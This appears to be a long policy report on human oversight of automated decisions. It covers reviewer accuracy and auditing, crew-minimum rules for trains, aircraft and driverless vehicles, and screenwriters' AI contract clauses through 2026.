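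AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023, so human reviewers are now the weaker partner on more tasks. If the pattern in these experiments still holds, adding a person to check a current system will reduce its accuracy more often than it did then. The meta-analysis cannot be used to estimate how often, because it covers tasks that researchers chose, not a sample of real workplaces.

Using people differently may avoid the loss. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed humans and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because humans and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. A doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis before forming an opinion may lose some of that benefit. To keep it, an employer should probably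 collect the two diagnoses separately and then compare them.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Whether a reviewer helps or does harm depends partly on how often the software is wrong. Suppose that software makes 10,000 decisions, and that a reviewer catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones but also reverses 1 per cent of the right ones. The table shows the results if 5 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong, and if 1 per cent are.

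| | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 150 | 30 |
| Right decisions the reviewer reverses | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 445 | 169 |
| Override rate | 2.45% | 1.29% |

The reviewer is equally careful in both columns, but the better software leaves few errors to correct and almost 10,000 right decisions that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. Even a low rate of false alarms therefore adds more errors than the reviewer corrects.

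The break-even point is the error rate at which the two effects cancel out. If *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, the reviewer corrects 0.30 × *e* of all decisions and spoils 0.01 × (1 − *e*). Setting these equal gives 0.31 × *e* = 0.01, so *e* is about 3.2 per cent. This reviewer reduces errors if the software is wrong more often than that and adds to them if it is wrong less often. For any reviewer, the break-even rate is the share of right decisions they reverse, divided by the sum of that share and the share of wrong decisions they catch.

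The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly cutting off someone's only income is usually worse than paying one claim too many. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, the break-even rate falls to 0.01/3.01, or about 0.3 per cent, and the reviewer is worth having in both columns. Lawmakers who want a human check on very accurate software therefore need to say which errors matter most, as do employers who have someone approve an AI agent's actions one by one.

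The effect of review also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, and that 500 people ask for a review, including 60 of the 100 with a wrong decision. Now 12 per cent of the reviewer's cases are wrong, well above break-even. The reviewer corrects 18 errors and introduces about 4, leaving 86 wrong decisions, compared with 169 if every decision were reviewed. This is a good argument for guaranteeing review on request when software is accurate, but such a guarantee doesn't help the 40 people with wrong decisions who never ask.

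### Losing the ability to check

The example also assumes that the reviewer keeps catching 30 per cent of errors. In practice, people may get worse at a task when a machine does most of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about factory automation in 1983, and some evidence now supports it in medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards.

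The researchers compared two periods, so some other change between them may account for part of the decline. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. If it is real, it is a bigger problem for oversight than for everyday treatment. The AI may make up the difference in treatment, but someone checking for growths the AI has missed needs the skill that seems to have weakened.

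A second risk is that reviewers stop checking the system's answers. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own experiments that systems that simply gave people the answer led them to rely on the system more over time. When the system later gave wrong answers, people who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. He recommends testing reviewers after they have used a system for a long time, because they would be most alert in the first week.

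If the reviewer in the example became less attentive and caught only 10 per cent of errors, the break-even rate would rise from 3.2 to about 9 per cent. The Allegheny workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Regularly deciding cases without seeing the machine's answer might preserve the skill, but an employer that bought the software to save time has little incentive to arrange this.

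### How to tell whether a reviewer is a rubber stamp

A low override rate is a reason to suspect rubber-stamping but does not prove it, because reviewers with similar rates can leave very different numbers of errors. Given the figures in the first column of the table, a reviewer who caught half of the errors and never reversed a correct decision would have an override rate of 2.5 per cent and leave 250 errors. The reviewer in the table has almost the same rate and leaves 445. Someone who reversed 245 cases picked at random would match the table reviewer's rate exactly and leave about 720.

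An auditor can get a better estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some among the reviewer's cases, as long as the auditor removes them before they affect anyone. Even ten planted errors are informative, because a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors has only about a 3 per cent chance of missing all ten. A reviewer who does miss all ten is very likely worse than that. Measuring the catch rate with any precision takes more planted errors. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 100, the true rate is between about 21 and 39 per cent.

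The planted errors have to resemble the ones the system makes. If the auditor plants cases with the wrong name at the top, but the system's actual fault is undervaluing part-time work, a reviewer could pass the test and still miss every error that matters. The test also doesn't detect correct decisions that the reviewer reverses, so the auditor should have somebody check a sample of the overrides.

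Time per case is easier to measure because the software usually records it. A very short time can show that no real review took place, as at Cigna, where 1.2 seconds would not have been enough to open a file. Longer times don't prove that a review happened, since a reviewer may leave a case open without reading it. Auditors should compare the recorded time with the time a competent person needs to read the same material. They should also check whether reviewers opened the file at all, and whether they approved cases one at a time or in batches.

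In a blind second review, another qualified person decides the same case without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. Disagreements go to a third person or a panel, since the second reviewer can be wrong too. This method finds the system's real errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant, but it needs a lot of cases. In the 5 per cent example, a reviewer who accepts everything leaves errors in 5 per cent of accepted results, and the reviewer in the table leaves them in about 3.6 per cent. In a sample of 200 accepted cases, that would be roughly 10 errors for the reviewer who accepts everything and 7 for the one in the table, a gap that could easily be chance. In a sample of 2,000, the difference between 100 and 72 would be fairly convincing.

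None of this works as well for predictions like VioGén's, because a second officer doesn't know what will happen either. The ministry could instead publish what later happened to women whose scores the police had raised, lowered or left unchanged. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a woman whose score an officer raises also gets more protection, which may be why she isn't harmed.

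### Green's objections

Green thinks governments should not rely on reviewers. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green's first objection is that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges override risk scores, it is often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green also finds that explanations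 can make matters worse, because people trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with reasons.

Like Sterz and colleagues, Green finds it contradictory to have staff check software that an agency bought because it outperforms them. He finds another contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court.

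The second objection is that the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt bad systems and to blame junior staff for them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. Both the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. This is a clear example of a moral crumple zone. Green would hold the people who decided to buy and use such a system responsible.

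He proposes replacing these policies with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify it in writing. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency must show that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment. If it plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must run experiments showing that they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. It must also monitor the staff afterwards.

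In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission for surveillance technology.

### The case for keeping reviewers

De-Arteaga and colleagues provide the best counterexample to Green's first objection, and he acknowledges it. The Allegheny workers protected some families from a fault that the county had not yet noticed. Testing the algorithm before adoption, as Green proposes, might not have caught the fault, because it lay in the live data and the model could have passed. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such faults are always a risk, so designers should make it easier for people to find and correct them.

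Poor results may reflect poor working conditions more than the limits of human attention. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, returned to the Polish job centres and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all influenced what the clerks did. An employer or a legislature can change all of these. A clerk with clear power to alter a profile, and time to discuss it with the applicant, might have behaved differently.

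This is plausible, but so far it is mostly a reason to run better trials. Green allows for it, since he would let an agency use reviewers once it had shown that they help. The disagreement is largely about who has to produce the evidence. Green seems right that the agency should, at least for new systems, because it controls the working conditions and has the data. Part of his own proposal is also untested. Agencies would write the reports on systems they already want, and a busy city council could approve those reports with little thought, just as a tired clerk could approve a system's decisions.

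Reviewers may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. The break-even calculation leaves these out, and a government could reasonably accept a few more errors to get them. But reviewers can provide them only if they read the file and hear from the person concerned, which Cigna's doctors did not do.

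## Crew minimums on trains, aircraft and driverless vehicles, 2013–2026

Someone aboard a moving vehicle may have only seconds to act and may need to do something by hand, whereas a clerk who doubts a computer's decision can put the file aside until the next day. Regulators considered these reasons for crew minimums again after an oil train with a one-person crew destroyed the centre of a Canadian town.

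### Lac-Mégantic and the return of the crew rule

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and went off duty. A fire broke out on the lead locomotive. The firefighters who put it out also shut down the engine, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The air slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to evacuate.

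The engineer had set seven hand brakes, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that the train needed at least 17. He had also tested them with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so he could not tell whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. A colleague might have set more brakes or noticed the faulty test, but the board could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. A second crew member would also have gone off duty before the train began to roll.

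By then American freight trains normally had two people aboard, but no federal rule specifically required this. In March 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing* proposed a minimum of two, with some exceptions. The agency admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person trains were more dangerous. It relied instead on six research reports and two accidents from 2013, Lac-Mégantic and a December collision near Casselton, North Dakota, where crew members had helped contain an oil fire.

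The agency withdrew the proposal in 2019, during the first Trump administration. It said the reports did not show one-person crews to be less safe, and that a crew minimum would hold back automation. It also declared that its decision overrode state crew laws. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The judges accepted that the agency could drop its own proposal, but held that by overriding state laws it had in effect authorised one-person trains nationwide without giving proper notice or answering the safety objections.

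The agency tried again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 per cent of them in favour. It issued the final rule in April 2024.

### How the 2024 rule works

The Federal Railroad Administration requires at least two crew members on each train unless an exception applies. Most crews consist of an engineer and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns, but the rule does not require the second person to be a conductor. The engineers' union, BLET, wants Congress to require one, and its president, Mark Wallace, distinguishes between "protecting a number" and protecting qualified people. In its proposal, the agency itself expected a second crew member who was not a conductor to know less about safety and contribute less to the team (Federal Railroad Administration, 2022).

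The second person can ride anywhere on the train, including outside the engineer's cab, if they can do their work and talk directly to the engineer. They can also get off temporarily when a task requires it. Someone in another locomotive can still set hand brakes but is less likely to notice that the engineer has fallen asleep.

A conductor who follows the train by road does not count toward the crew minimum. This matters because Union Pacific, one of the largest railroads, had wanted to move conductors from the cab into trucks, where each could serve several trains.

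The rule does not cover trains run by remote control. In these operations a worker, usually on the ground in a rail yard, drives the locomotive with a portable control unit. The rule also exempts some tourist and passenger trains, and freight trains moving at 10 miles an hour or less while being loaded at a mine.

There are two other ways to run a train with one person. The first is open to small and medium-sized railroads and requires only written notice to the agency. These railroads can continue one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect in June 2024, even with dangerous cargo. They can also start new ones, but not with the hazardous materials the rule lists, such as 20 or more loaded tank cars of certain chemicals.

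These railroads must plan for emergencies that a lone engineer could not easily handle, such as a derailment, a chemical leak or an ambulance stuck behind a stopped train. They must specify who will help and how soon they expect that help to arrive. The locomotive also needs an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a set time and stops the train if the engineer still does not respond.

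The largest railroads need special approval, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying the listed materials with a crew of one. The applicant must list every task involved in preparing, driving and securing the train, and say whether the engineer, another employee or a machine will do it. It must also show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people. The public has 60 days to comment. The agency normally decides within 120 days, but the railroad must keep waiting if the decision takes longer.

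Unlike the old full-crew laws, the rule specifies what a railroad would have to prove to run a train without a second crew member. Its critics doubt that any large railroad could prove it. Vantuono, in *FRA Crew Size Rule*, predicted that one-person operation would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

### The ruling of August 2026

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on 11 August 2026. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, found four reasonable grounds for the rule.

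- Freight trains had grown, some to nearly three miles, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022. The agency thought this called for caution, especially since some tasks, such as securing a train with hand brakes, need a second person.
- Research on the mental demands of train work suggested that a lone engineer would lose a colleague who could notice and correct mistakes.
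- Positive train control, the automatic system that can stop a train before a collision or a speeding accident, still suffered from outages and faults. The agency also counted eight safety functions of a conductor that the system does not perform.
- Railroad workers described accidents that a second person had prevented. One former engineer had sounded his horn and bell at a small child on the track without effect. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away.

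The accident trend is the weakest of these. Nearly all the trains involved would have had at least two people aboard, so the rise in human error is weak evidence about one-person crews. It might even suggest that a second person prevents fewer mistakes than the agency hoped. The tasks done by hand are much better evidence, because train control software cannot replace a person who climbs down to turn a brake wheel.

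As in the Arkansas cases, the court had to decide only whether the rule was reasonable. The judges quoted an earlier opinion: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." Major rail accidents are rare, and the judges did not want to make the agency wait for enough of them to provide statistical evidence.

Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented on two grounds, one of which was that the agency had reversed its 2019 position without a good explanation. She said it relied on the same six reports it had found insufficient in 2019. Its evidence of longer trains came from a study that ended in 2017, and its evidence of uncertainty about new technology came from a report published in 2009. The majority replied that the 2019 decision had stopped being agency policy when the Ninth Circuit threw it out, and that the agency had explained itself well enough anyway.

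Branch also disagreed with the majority about cost. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and alerters. This estimate did not include wages for second crew members. The majority thought railroads could avoid paying those wages by proving that one person was safe. Branch answered that railroads would have to keep paying two people until they got approval, and indefinitely if they never got it.

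Her argument is stronger. According to Vantuono, labour agreements already kept the largest railroads from running one-person trains. As long as those agreements last, the rule adds almost nothing to these railroads' wage costs and prevents almost no accidents. If the unions ever agreed to smaller crews, the rule might save lives and would certainly add to wage costs. The agency counted the safety benefit from the second situation but the wage cost from the first. The GW Regulatory Studies Center had criticised the 2022 proposal partly because railroads already employed at least two people per train.

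The trade associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. In *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, the National Taxpayers Union expected a request for all twelve of the court's judges to hear the case, followed by an appeal to the Supreme Court. Neither had been reported by early December. The first Trump administration had withdrawn the rule's predecessor, but the second had defended the rule in court.

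### Why the accident data are so thin

The railroads' best evidence was a study they had commissioned from Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm, which found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. But few railroads have tried one-person crews, so the lack of evidence is unsurprising. The agency knew of 14 smaller railroads that ran one-person freight trains in 2016, and only seven of them still did by 2021.

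Suppose two-person trains have one serious accident per million miles. A railroad would have to run one-person trains for about three million miles without a serious accident to be 95 per cent confident that their rate was no higher. A short line that runs 50 miles a day, 250 days a year, would need 240 years. Neither the agency nor a railroad applying for special approval can therefore use short lines' accident records to show whether one-person trains are more dangerous. In practice, applicants will have to rely on the task-by-task risk assessment, which the rule lets them do without statistics.

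One-person freight trains are normal in much of Europe, but the agency discounted this experience because foreign accident figures generally do not separate one-person trains from others, and because the trains and lines are too different from American ones. American freight trains are usually longer and often exchange or rearrange cars along the way. The agency considered Canada the best comparison, and Canada requires two people on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods.

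The mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains about a mile and a half long in Western Australia since 2018 with nobody aboard, so length alone is not a good reason to ignore foreign evidence. These trains are good evidence that software can drive a heavy train. But Rio Tinto owns the trains, the track and the mines, and the trains repeat the same trip between mine and port. Their record is much less informative about a mixed freight train that has to drop off six cars at a factory and then blocks the only road into a town.

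### Jobs for life at Union Pacific

In 2025 Union Pacific planned to merge with Norfolk Southern, another of the largest American railroads. That September it promised members of SMART-TD, the main conductors' union, jobs for life if the merger went ahead, and the union agreed to support the merger.

The crew rule keeps conductors on trains unless the agency approves a smaller crew. The guarantee alone would not necessarily do so, but it could make one-person trains less attractive for a while, because a railroad that has to keep paying its conductors saves little by removing them from trains. Most of the savings would come as conductors left the railroad.

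### One pilot in the cruise

Airliners have kept the two-pilot crew that a presidential task force endorsed in 1981. American airlines must carry at least two pilots, no matter how capable the aircraft is. On long flights they carry three or four, who take turns resting so that two can stay at the controls.

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Airbus has worked on the idea for its A350 with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls it extended minimum-crew operations. The change would cut the crew on some long flights from three or four pilots to two.

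The case for leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise is that this phase is usually quiet and the autopilot does most of the flying. The rules already let one pilot leave the cockpit briefly, for example to use the toilet. Airlines would save money and could fly more with the pilots they have, and a second pilot would still be on board.

EASA commissioned a study of the idea and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. The lone pilot might become ill or fall asleep, and would have no one to check their work. The resting pilot would need time to wake up fully before taking over. To use the toilet, the lone pilot would have to either wake a colleague or leave the controls unattended. The study was no more favourable to flying with a single pilot for the whole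 flight.

Pilots' unions had campaigned against both ideas under the slogan "One Means None". The unions have an interest in keeping the jobs, but two incidents support their concern about the cruise phase of flight.

In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The aircraft flew for about ten minutes with no conscious pilot at the controls before the captain got back into the cockpit and diverted to Madrid. Supporters of smaller crews would point out that the autopilot kept the aircraft stable, but the captain was awake and trying to return. If he had been asleep, a machine would have had to detect the problem and wake him.

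The emergency on Air France Flight 447 developed much faster. In 2009 its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic while two co-pilots were flying and the captain was resting. The captain returned about a minute and a half later but did not work out what was happening, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after that, killing all 228 people aboard. The crash suggests that a pilot called back from rest may arrive too late to help. It is poor evidence for the general value of a second pilot, because two were already at the controls.

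After the study, EASA turned to research on "smart" cockpit technology instead of preparing rules for flying with one pilot during cruise. That technology may eventually weaken the unions' case. Since 2020 American regulators have certified a system for some small aircraft that can choose an airport, radio controllers and land if the pilot cannot. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025. An airliner would need a far more reliable version that could also handle failures of the aircraft itself. Airliners in Europe and the United States still need two pilots.

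### The safety driver in Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had designed the software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people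 to one.

The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine work well. Prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

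Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone, though many people regard her as a textbook case. She had more control than the term usually implies, because the brake pedal worked, she was free to use it, and a driver watching the road could very probably have avoided the crash. Although only Vasquez was convicted, Uber shared the responsibility. It had built a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours in which almost nothing happened, and it knew that people are bad at this.

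Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, will generally give the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving system is in control. The company behind the system will be responsible instead. The law would not have helped Vasquez, because test drivers supervise systems that nobody has yet authorised to drive alone.

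### Where the law still requires a human in the vehicle

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless vehicles but does not require a person on board.

Unions have fought hardest over trucks. In California, the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed two bills that would have required a trained human in heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed them in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's regulators already had the power to set safety rules. At the time, those regulators still barred heavy driverless trucks. In April 2025 they proposed allowing them, starting with tests that have a safety driver.

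New York has been more cautious. Waymo's 2025 permit to test in New York City required a trained specialist behind the wheel. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis elsewhere in the state, then withdrew the plan.

Other countries require a person but let them work remotely. Germany's 2021 law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a technical supervisor can switch them off from a distance. Chinese guidelines issued in December 2023 set a minimum of one remote worker for every three fully driverless taxis.

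Remote staff can be overwhelmed when many vehicles need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered many dead traffic lights and sent more requests for confirmation than the company's staff could quickly answer. Some cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic. A staffing ratio based on an ordinary day would not have prevented this, because the power cut caused many cars to request help at the same time.

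A person can also be in the vehicle without having anything to do, which critics call featherbedding when a union demands it. In May 2025 the trucking company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. Aurora said the observer would not drive and that the truck did not need one.

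American federal law does not require a human in a driverless truck, but one old rule was written for trucks with drivers. When a truck breaks down on a highway, the driver has ten minutes to put out warning devices such as reflective triangles, some of them about 100 feet away. Railway brakemen once had a similar duty. Aurora, a driverless truck company, wanted to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025 after Aurora sued.

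### What the required person can physically do

The need to steer and brake is no longer a good reason to put someone in every driverless taxi. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company has an interest in the result, but it also has a large record of driving without human drivers, and the railroads have no comparable record.

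Driverless taxis still need people for some tasks. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, but a person in the car would probably have got out to look.

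The table compares what a person on board can do in each case, and how long it would take to get someone else there.

| Vehicle | What the person can do | When other help could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Freight train | Set hand brakes, separate cars, throw a hand-operated switch, warn traffic at a crossing | Minutes near a rail yard, possibly hours in remote country |
| Airliner | Take over from a pilot who collapses, catch mistakes, share the work in an emergency | Not until the aircraft lands |
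| Driverless taxi | Look under and around the car, help an injured passenger | Often minutes |
| Driverless truck | Put out warning triangles, check the load and tyres | Minutes to hours, depending on the highway |

The case for requiring a second pilot is the strongest of these today, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help. But most of that pilot's work is judgment and control, and software is getting better at both. If a machine could land a damaged airliner as reliably as a rested pilot, much of the safety case for a second pilot would disappear.

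On a train, the work of the second crew member, the conductor, is harder to automate but easier to move off the vehicle. The conductor can apply the emergency brake without the engineer's permission, but once the train has stopped, someone who arrives by road can set the hand brakes or clear a crossing just as well. The safety lost by taking the conductor off the train therefore depends largely on how quickly that person can get there. A fifteen-minute wait might be acceptable for a short gravel train near a rail yard, but not for a mile-long train of oil tankers outside a town.

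For driverless taxis, a limit on response time would make more sense than a person in every car. A city could require companies to answer a stopped car's request for help within one minute and get someone to the car within 15, even during a power cut. This would create jobs with real work, though far fewer than the driving jobs lost.

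## AI clauses for screenwriters, actors and journalists, 2023–2026

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios and streaming services. The guild wanted better pay from streaming and larger writing staffs. It had also proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite scripts, the use of AI output as source material (the novel, article or other work on which a script is based), and the training of AI on scripts written under the guild's contract. The studios rejected the AI proposal and offered annual meetings about new technology.

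The Writers Guild of America first proposed a rule that would have guaranteed that a person wrote every script. After a 148-day strike, it accepted narrower protections. Article 72 of the new contract lets studios use generative AI but limits their ability to use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit.

### Article 72 clause by clause

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the definition that opens the article, neither generative AI nor the older kinds used in visual effects can be a "writer". Their output therefore cannot be "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, outlines and other writing it covers, so a studio cannot list a chatbot as co-author and give the human half the credit.

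Under the next clause, AI-generated text that a studio gives a writer does not count as assigned material, which would affect the writer's fee, or as source material, which would affect the credit. The studio also cannot use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", which the author of an original story keeps after selling the script and which can include payments for sequels. The clause applies only if nobody has published or exploited the text before, so a studio that first sold an AI-generated story as an e-book might argue that the story was ordinary source material.

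Studios must also tell writers if AI generated all or part of any material they hand over. This clause is hard to enforce because writers often cannot recognize AI-generated material by reading it. The studio may not know either, if a producer used a chatbot to draft notes and did not mention it. The guild asks members who come across AI at work to report it.

A writer may use AI only if the studio consents and the writer follows its policies, but the studio cannot require the writer to use it, so either side can keep AI out of the writer's own work. The writer's right to refuse is weaker in practice because most screenwriters move from job to job, and a studio can hire someone more willing next time.

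The guild did not win the ban on AI training it sought, but it reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already prohibits training AI on its members' work. The studios agreed to meet with the guild to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

### A studio starts with an AI-generated screenplay

The guild's minimum fees depend on the film's budget and on what the writer has to deliver, and a rewrite pays much less than a first screenplay. Suppose the minimums are $120,000 for a first screenplay and $35,000 for a rewrite, and a studio asks a writer to fix a complete screenplay it generated with AI. Under Article 72 the writer is the first writer, so the studio owes $120,000. It would owe $35,000 if the AI's version counted as a first draft.

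The difference also affects employers' contributions to the guild's health fund. The 2026 contract initially sets these at 16.25 per cent of a writer's earnings, up to a ceiling (WGA, 2026). That comes to $19,500 on the first-writer fee and about $5,700 on the rewrite fee.

Studios can fairly object that, like newspapers paying for bogus type, they are paying for something they already have. But unlike the newspapers, they want to use what the writer produces. Turning a bad AI screenplay into a good one may also take as long as starting again. The objection will become stronger as AI drafts improve, because the writer will do less work for the same fee.

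The clause sets the price of hiring a writer but doesn't require a studio to hire one. Suppose a studio normally commissions ten screenplays for every film it makes, at a total cost of $1.2 million. It could instead generate ten with AI, pick the best and pay one writer $120,000 to work on it. That writer would receive everything Article 72 requires, but nine other writers would lose the work.

The studio could even film the AI's screenplay without hiring a writer, but copyright law gives it a reason not to. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for American copyright, so a studio might be unable to stop others from copying a script that no person wrote. This protects writers only as long as the law stays the same, and a little human rewriting may be enough to meet the requirement.

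### Minimum staff for writers' rooms

The 2023 contract also gives television writers more protection by setting a minimum size for writers' rooms, the groups that plan and write a series together. Once a studio approves a series, it must hire at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve episodes, and six for thirteen or more. They are guaranteed 20 weeks' work, or work for as long as the room runs if that is shorter. The guild had asked for six to twelve writers.

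The minimum size for writers' rooms guarantees human presence, much like a crew minimum on a train. Under Article 72, AI is not a writer, so it cannot fill one of the required places. A studio that generates a whole season of scripts with AI must still employ the minimum number of writers.

The minimum does not apply if one writer writes every episode of the season. Without this exception, creators who prefer to write alone, such as Mike White of *The White Lotus*, would have to hire other writers, which would be the most obvious case of featherbedding. But the exception leaves a gap, because a studio could hire one writer to revise a season of AI-generated scripts. It would have to pay that writer as the first writer of each episode, but it would not have to hire the other four or five.

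The contract also doesn't specify how the writers in a room spend their time, so they could invent the story themselves or spend 20 weeks correcting AI-generated outlines.

### Who decides what ends up in the script

Neither Article 72 nor the staffing rule gives writers the final say over a script. The studio usually owns it and can bring in other writers, cut scenes or change the ending. It can also use AI to alter the dialogue after the writer has left. The duty to disclose AI material covers what the studio gives a writer, so a writer who has already finished may never hear about those changes.

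Because AI cannot receive a writing credit, that writer might then be the only credited author of lines that no person wrote. Critics who disliked those lines would blame the writer, which is at least a mild version of a moral crumple zone.

Credit is different because the guild settles disputes over it. Under the rules in WGA (2023), a writer who disagrees with the credits the studio proposes for a film can ask for arbitration by a guild committee. The committee reads the scripts and source material and normally has 21 business days to decide, or ten in an emergency. The studio must accept its decision. The contract therefore guarantees that people from the writers' own profession can decide who wrote a film, although the studio still controls the film's content.

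A critic can reasonably conclude that the AI clauses protect pay and credit much better than creative control. Some of the guild's advice also focuses on pay. The guild tells members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings because a transcript would amount to free written material, though a transcript could also make it easier for a studio to develop the idea without the writer.

The guild says it aims to protect both creative work and compensation, and it has two good answers to the critic. First, screenwriters did not have the final say before AI either. Studios have always replaced writers and rewritten their scripts, so it is unreasonable to expect an AI clause to give writers a power that decades of bargaining did not. Second, pay affects creative decisions. If starting with an AI draft saves a studio nothing on the writer's fee, the studio has less reason to start with one, and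 the writer is more likely to begin with an idea of their own.

The second answer is convincing when the studio would hire a writer anyway, as it usually must for a television series. It is much weaker for films, where the studio can save money by hiring fewer writers.

### The 2026 agreement

Guild members ratified the next contract by 90.38 per cent. It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a four-year term instead of the usual three. It keeps the 2023 AI protections and adds a rule about training. If a company licenses writers' scripts, or the films and programmes made from them, to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the guild in writing and include any payment to writers. The guild can then ask for a meeting.

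The notice rule gives the guild information about these deals but no power to stop them, and does not by itself entitle writers to a share of the money. It also does not cover AI developers who use scripts without a licence. Because the studios usually own the copyright, the guild has had to press them to act. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work. It has also supported the New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

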